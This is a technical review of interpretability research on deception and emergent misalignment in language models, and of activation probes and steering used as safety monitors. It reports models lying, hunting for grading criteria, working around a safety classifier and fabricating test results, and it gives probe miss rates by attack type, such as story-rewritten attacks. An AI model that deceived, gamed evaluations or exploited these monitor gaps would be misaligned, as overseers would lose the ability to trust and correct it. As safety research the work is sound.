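The number of features an autoencoder learns for one concept depends partly on the size of its dictionary. Suppose honest replies are at (0, 0), lies about facts at (2, 1) and lies about plans at (2, −1). If the dictionary has only one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), which is active for both kinds of lie but loses the second coordinate. With two features, the autoencoder can give each kind of lie its own and reproduce both exactly. Researchers call this feature splitting.

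With room for three features, the autoencoder could keep (1, 0) as a general lying feature and use (0, 1) and (0, −1) to mark the kind of lie. Each lie would then activate two features, with a total activation of 3, whereas a single feature dedicated to that kind of lie would have an activation of only √5 ≈ 2.24. Training therefore favours the dedicated features. A researcher who searched the resulting dictionary would find two deception features and no general one, even though the first number is still 2 for every lie.

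A general feature can also remain but fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. Suppose most lies are at (2, 0), but lies that involve a forged document are at (2, 1). Separate features for lying, (1, 0), and forgery, (0, 1), would need a total activation of 3 to represent a forgery. If the forgery feature points along (2, 1) instead, it can represent the forgery alone with an activation of about 2.24, and the lying feature stays inactive. This effect is called feature absorption. Someone who saw the (1, 0) feature respond to every other kind of lie would reasonably label it "lying" and would not expect it to miss forgeries.

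Real dictionaries are large enough for both effects to occur. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a dictionary with 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found separate features for sarcastic advice, sarcasm in reported speech and sarcasm in fiction. Their directions were more alike than those of random features but far from identical, as we would expect if a broader sarcasm feature had split.

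### Features labelled as deception

Because features get their names from the texts that activate them most, a feature that responds to stories about liars may get the label "deception" even if it stays inactive when the model itself lies.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such labels with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide their team. They wrote a fake game history that made the model the secret leader of one team, then had the other players demand to know its side. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, and nobody would enforce the rule against lying. Each of the 38 models played 2 to 30 games, and all of them lied at least once.

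In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and it may have been responding to the game's secret roles. DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Even with these features set to their minimum, the model kept lying about which team it was on. Lowering a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics.

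The samples are small, but the result is consistent with the problem with labels. It is also consistent with feature splitting and absorption, which could leave the relevant signal in features that nobody had labelled as deceptive.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared all feature activations on 149 insider-trading prompts. The activations separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. The researchers suggest that the features capture ethical decision-making. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may only have distinguished replies that contain a trade from replies that do not.

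Wang and colleagues had more success with a deception feature. They found it by training GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests and looking for features that became more active afterwards. It was most active in conversations where one character deceives another. Strengthening the feature made GPT-4o more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have.

The two results are compatible. Strengthening a feature can promote deception even if some lies don't depend on that feature, and DeLeeuw and colleagues mainly tested whether weakening features would stop lies. Wang and colleagues also chose their feature for its change in activity and its effect, and named it afterwards. The same search found a feature for descriptions of crimes. This feature increased sabotage of safety oversight, false claims about tools and invented facts, which most people would put in different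 categories.

### One narrow fault, many kinds of misconduct

The best-known evidence for a broad grouping comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small data set. In the first reported case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

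The misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the code. Nadaf could not reproduce this contrast in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where training on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and training on the educational version led to 4.5–8.0%.

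Training on many other narrow faults has the same effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, and that model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona".

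Some related findings depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. The sudden weight changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

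### Persona features and persona vectors

To find what the wrong advice had changed, Wang and colleagues measured every feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent.

The strongest of the ten features, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Six of the others had some connection to sarcasm, and the remaining three to fiction or first-person narrative. None of the ten was a feature for harm or deception as such. Weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so they are good candidates for a grouping that cuts across the usual safety categories.

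The toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the tests. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, then steered the original models with single features:

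| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned replies with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

The labels describe rather different characters. Even within Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of world domination, another produced lectures on the proper roles of men and women, and a third produced calls for collective mobilisation. A feature that caused misalignment was not always the one that fine-tuning relied on. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, weakening the strongest feature did not correct the fine-tuned models across all three subjects.

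Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidate features per model by their labels, looking for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. The labels were informative, since random features from the same pool of most-changed features almost never caused misalignment. But this selection favours groupings that people already have words for.

Persona vectors depend on human words, because researchers first name a trait, such as "evil", and then look for a matching vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found these vectors by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. The vectors predicted and controlled the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produced, which is good evidence that a vector for "evil" affects behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports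 that persona vectors can also identify the training data that will bring out a given trait.

### Whether different faults share one direction

If models have a single category of bad character, training them on different narrow faults should push them in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found support for this. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned replies. The directions from models trained on different data sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from other models also made them better behaved.

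Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that those data sets all consisted of advice. They added insecure code and a set of odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as programming tasks with the same content:

| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
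| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and odd preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and odd preferences as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for a taste for bad music than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. The format of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the kind of fault. A direction that represents bad character should not change this much when only the format changes.

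Ablation gave a similar result. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. That rate fell to 1.3% when they removed the model's own direction and rose to 15.3% when they instead removed the direction taken from the insecure-code model. Removing a random direction for comparison would help show how much of that increase came from general disruption.

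They also found that misalignment spread most to prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73, but they calculated this from groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. When they instead prompted models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, and they concluded that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. However, the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. In Olmo it was −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning.

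Two other studies support an answer between one direction and many. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared directions from four training sets in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After they rescaled the activations to keep a few dimensions from dominating, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the low values. They describe the persona as a partly shared subspace in which each training set has a largely distinct direction.

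Nadaf found more sharing by starting from the model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects. Any two of these subspaces overlapped by about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. But prompts about writing style gave a higher overlap of 0.80. Subspaces may overlap because the prompts use similar words for every subject, so the interventions are better evidence of sharing than the overlap is.

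Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace had no effect. But removing the identified subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. The subspace therefore matters for learning to give bad advice, but the result doesn't show that broad misconduct has a separate cause that can be removed alone.

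### Narrow solutions that fit the same data

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. If this narrow solution exists but training usually finds a broad one that also worsens behavior elsewhere, the broad grouping is probably easy for the model to use. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution also fits the data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in search of a narrow solution. They found no strong case in which a model learned the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

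Drake and Eberstadt compared two ways of fine-tuning the same Qwen model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only small additional matrices. When trained on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code. With LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% with the smallest matrices to 1.3% with the largest.

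They suggest that a low-capacity method produces insecure code through an existing persona because this requires little capacity, whereas full fine-tuning can build a dedicated solution. Capacity is not the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers, and the smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment from insecure code at any LoRA size.

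In one experiment, Drake and Eberstadt found the direction hard to control. When they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Training seems to have compensated by strengthening the persona. Nadaf had removed the whole subspace at every step, which made it harder for training to compensate.

### Distance from the assistant

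Misconduct could also spread because a model stops acting as an assistant, regardless of the role it takes on instead. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role. They looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, close to the models' normal assistant character, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the normal assistant's average activation and the average over all roles. They used no labels for harm or deception to define it, although people and a language model chose the roles.

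Lu and colleagues had a model play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant along the axis, the more often it gave harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. Models also drifted away from the assistant without any jailbreak, especially when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature.

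To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum score *τ* on the axis. With *v* as the axis and *h* as the activation, they applied

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

This leaves *h* unchanged if its score is above *τ* and otherwise raises the score to *τ*. Applying it at several layers cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with little effect on general abilities.

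But the axis does not measure how harmful a role is. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant role makes harmful traits possible, and that the new role determines whether they appear.

This may explain part of emergent misalignment. In Vetter and colleagues' Llama model, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment after training on bad medical data from 22.9% to 1.7%. But a general loss of post-training is not enough to explain misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on code moved activations back towards the base model by similar amounts whether the code was secure or insecure, and whether or not the model became misaligned.

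Emotion may be another trait behind several kinds of misconduct. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts consistently across many contexts. These representations varied mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, and steering them changed how often the model misbehaved. A direction for an emotion could therefore affect behavior in several safety categories without representing any of them.

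### "Bad character" as another human label

Arguments for a single category of bad character often rely on a single score. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, the judge rated how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" each reply was. A feature that increases harmful advice and another that increases lying would both raise this score, so it cannot show whether the two behaviours occur together.

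Wang and colleagues measured different kinds of misconduct separately and found that they did not all increase together. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. The toxic persona feature also increased oversight sabotage and invented facts, but not false claims about tools. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violated privacy more often, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature produced the same pattern of misconduct as any fine-tuned model.

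These results are evidence against models having a single internal category for all harm and deception. They fit better with a set of overlapping characters, each with its own mix of faults. Some of those mixes include faults from more than one safety category, so tests built around one category would miss them.

"Character" and "persona" may be misleading words too. Gupta and colleagues argue that research on emergent misalignment, deception and sycophancy often overinterprets behaviour because its concepts are ambiguous and its causal tests are weak. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the texts that most activated their features. Some features matched villains and domination, but the sarcasm features matched pages on widely varying topics that shared a mocking or cynical tone. Such a feature may represent a way of writing rather than a character. An assistant that adopts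 it would give bad advice because sarcastic advice is usually the opposite of good advice.

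## What probes and steering built on named concepts do in use

Companies that run language models have to monitor them for cyberattacks and weapons requests without knowing how many directions represent each category. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use activation probes for this and have published error rates. In their best systems, the probe flags suspicious conversations and a language model then checks them.

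### Detecting cyberattack requests in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for cyberattack help in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used their findings when it added probes to its Gemini products. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because the two can share much of their vocabulary, as do a question about how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and a request to attack a company. Cybersecurity experts therefore labelled both real attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

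The training data included short attacks and conversations that turn malicious over several turns. Kramár and colleagues held out attacks hidden in very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Here are the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier:

| Error | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
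|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
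| False alarms on long ordinary coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averaged scores over all the tokens. Suppose a 200-token attack scores 5 per token in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as without the attack. The second probe learns its weights in the same way but uses the highest value of a moving average, and it caught 98% of these attacks. The direction therefore did transfer to long prompts, and the first probe's misses don't show that Gemini represents those attacks differently. The second probe also raised many more false alarms, because a long conversation gives harmless passages more chances to score high.

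The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short inputs. Training a different probe on long prompts gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

No detector was best on every kind of attack. The selected probe caught almost all known jailbreaks but missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini may represent an attack inside a story differently, or the probe may have learned cues that the rewriting removed. We cannot tell which from the error rates alone.

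The results also depend on how the developer weighs errors against each other. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on security work less than half as heavily as a missed attack. A company whose customers are mostly security researchers would probably choose other weights and get a different threshold for the same probe.

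With their weights, the overall error was 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Gemini the 8% of inputs for which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### Probes as a first check in Claude

Anthropic built a similar system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores both the user's request and Claude's reply as Claude writes it. The probe reads activations from every layer, joined into one long list, so its weights do not define a direction at any single layer. It performed worse when it used fewer layers.

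Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 50%. To avoid this, they weighted the error at each token *t* by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / *τ*) / (sum of exp(*z*ₛ / *τ*) over all tokens *s*)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how strongly high scores dominate. A harmless beginning scores low and so gets little weight, which means the probe is not penalized for classifying it as harmless.

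When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier helped because they made different mistakes. On conversations from people hired to break the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

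In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent about 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability. These results are good evidence that the system as a whole works, but they do not show how much of the protection came from the probe.

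False-alarm rates changed between testing and use. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, those systems flagged only 0.073% and 0.038%. An average over all users can hide a high false-alarm rate for the people whose work is closest to the category. Biologists, for example, might get more false alarms than most users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

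The probe can also detect something broader than the harm that the system is meant to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a system in which the first probe flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a classifier then helps decide whether to block it. Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly help defenders, but blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to use them. If this policy changed, the developer could keep the same probe and retrain only the classifier.

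Anthropic tested the new boundary by sampling traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and having a language model grade it. The sample can show whether the classifier blocks the right requests, but it omits any the probes missed. The second check also has weaknesses, since Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that separate guard models can confuse harmfulness with refusal wording.

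### One general probe or several specialised ones

If deception divides into several kinds, a developer can train a single probe on varied examples of all of them. Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend choosing a specialised probe for the expected threat. A third option is to run a probe for each kind and raise an alarm if any of them fires.

Running every probe has a cost in false alarms. If ten independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, the share that at least one of them flags is

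1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

To keep the joint rate at 1%, each probe can flag only

1 − 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.1%

At such strict thresholds, a probe with a high AUROC may catch few lies. AUROC compares all lies with all honest replies, but a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring honest replies. Suppose 2% of honest replies are stories about villains that score higher than any lie, and all other honest replies score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies flags half of the villain stories and no lies.

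The catch rate also falls quickly when there is no such unusual group. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the share of lies caught at a false-alarm rate *f* is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *f*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of lies when it flags 1% of honest replies, and 22% when it flags 0.1%.

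This formula gives a rough comparison of the three designs. Suppose a general probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on each of ten kinds of lie. Each specialised probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on its own kind and scores the other kinds like honest replies:

| Design | Lies caught, 1% joint false alarms | Lies caught, 5.5% joint false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One general probe | 50% | 77% |
| One specialised probe, on its own kind only | 83% | 95% |
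| Ten specialised probes, alarm if any fires | 58% | 79% |

A specialised probe works best if the developer knows which kind of lie to expect, but it misses nearly all other kinds. Ten specialised probes catch somewhat more than the general probe at the strict threshold. That advantage depends on how good the general probe is, since it would catch 63% if its AUROC were 0.97. The gap nearly disappears at a looser threshold of 5.5%, which is about the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passed to its classifier. A mistake about how many representations a category has therefore matters less when a second check follows the probe.

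Real probes are rarely independent. Several of Natarajan and colleagues' type-specific probes gave similar scores, and such probes would flag many of the same honest replies. Their joint false-alarm rate would be lower than the formula suggests, but each extra probe would also catch less that the others miss. A developer can take the highest of the ten scores for each honest reply and use those maximums to set the threshold, which avoids assuming independence. This takes many honest replies, because at a rate of 0.1% even 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms per probe.

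Averaging the ten scores would not solve the problem, because nine of the probes would add mostly noise. Anthropic could average the scores from its probe and classifier because both were meant to detect the same harm.

### Named concepts in tests before release

Developers also use named concepts to search for misconduct before they release a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, Anthropic used an automated process to choose sparse autoencoder features for several concepts. The concepts included deception, evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Anthropic flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set.

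With 50 independent features, a rule like this would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic had Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. The process found real misconduct. In one case, the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its task while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. But the process cannot show how much misconduct the features missed.

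Readers can also infer more from the label of an active feature than the evidence supports. In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model then planned to have the user add it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. Anthropic also used a model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, but not a judgement that this was wrong. Someone who saw only the label "secrecy" might have inferred an intention to deceive.

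Measuring evaluation awareness was also difficult. Anthropic built a probe from the difference in means between prompts that said the situation was a test and prompts that described the same situation without saying so. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with judgements based on the verbal descriptions, possibly because it learned to detect explicit statements about testing, while the descriptions often pointed to awareness that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. Using the descriptions, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding work by its own staff, it found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

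For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on verbal descriptions of activations instead of probes for named concepts. Claude reviewed the descriptions and sorted its findings into patterns. In one pattern, the model recognised a test and behaved well anyway, while in another it recognised a test of refusal and complied with the harmful request. A single probe for evaluation awareness could give both patterns the same score.

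After rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game, the model claimed that one version had won decisively in test runs, although it had no way to run the game. The description of its activations at that point called the passage a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Such descriptions can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, but they can also invent details, as Anthropic had warned about its earlier tool. The transcripts had already been flagged for concerning behaviour, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is.

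Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that it is unclear how common awareness was. Anthropic counted a transcript only if the model's internal state showed awareness and this was connected to a concrete choice. A model that recognised a test but acted no differently would not count, so awareness alone could be more common than 43%. cheema also objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

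### Steering with a mixed direction

Steering can estimate such an effect if the vector changes only the intended concept. Anthropic subtracted three vectors in separate tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. The first contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that does not. The second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that behaves consistently.

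Subtracting these vectors made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased most, and the size of the effect differed between vectors, which a combined "evaluation awareness" vector would have hidden. Deception towards users rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

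The control vectors came from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it. These controls show that disturbing the activations was not enough to produce the full effect, but the effect could still come from a loss of general caution, since situations that involve tests or monitoring may also call for more care. A vector for caution in situations unrelated to testing would be a better control.

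Steering with a direction that mixes concepts can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search less likely, because the model more often recognised the action as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its negative associations. A developer who tried only one strength could misjudge the feature's effect.

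Steering along directions that seem unrelated to safety can still affect safety. Adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who steers a model towards a calmer tone could therefore make it less careful.

Steering can also change what a model says without changing its judgement, as when the refusal direction promoted the word "No". In the tests of evaluation awareness, a fall in remarks about being tested could mean that the model still recognised the tests but mentioned them less. The change in its behaviour is better evidence that the vectors did more than suppress those remarks. Asking the same question in several answer formats, and checking the model's actions as well as its words, helps separate changes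 in judgement from changes in wording.

An overall score can hide a type of misconduct that steering doesn't reduce. If a test set contains 90 lies about facts and 10 about plans, a vector that prevents 80 of the lies about facts and none of the lies about plans still reduces lying by 80%. Reporting each type separately would reveal the problem, and a second vector might fix it, as Baez and colleagues' two-vector steering did for sycophancy about opinions.

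These risks are harder for users to notice when a company steers a model without telling them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would do this with Claude Fable 5 in a narrow set of cases, to avoid helping people develop frontier AI models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism and instead visibly switched users to an older model. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Someone who triggers a false alarm under hidden steering may get a worse answer and have no reason to suspect it, while a visible switch at least lets them complain or use another tool.

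### What to report about a probe

A developer who publishes results for a named-concept probe should give enough detail for readers to tell what an alarm means. Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows what this can look like:

| Item | What to state | Example from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as a positive example, and whether the label describes a topic, request, reply or intention | Requests for help with cyberattacks, judged from the input alone |
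| Kinds covered | Every kind in the training data | Short and multi-turn attacks |
| Kinds held out | Kinds that appear only in testing, with separate results for each | Attacks in long prompts, known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories |
| Controls | Harmless examples that match the positive ones in topic, wording or length | Harmless security questions and long coding prompts |
| Threshold | How and on what data the developer set it, with catches and false alarms at that setting | Weighted errors on separate validation data |

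For a concept such as deception, the definition should also include how the developer established what the model believed. The controls should include a text-only classifier, since a probe that doesn't outperform it may have learned only the wording. If several probes or features can raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate should cover all of them combined and be measured on the kind of traffic the system will monitor.

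Developers also need a reason for the threshold they choose, because it reflects which errors they think matter more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. When a developer later narrows such a margin, changes the policy or retrains the model, it has to measure the error rates again.
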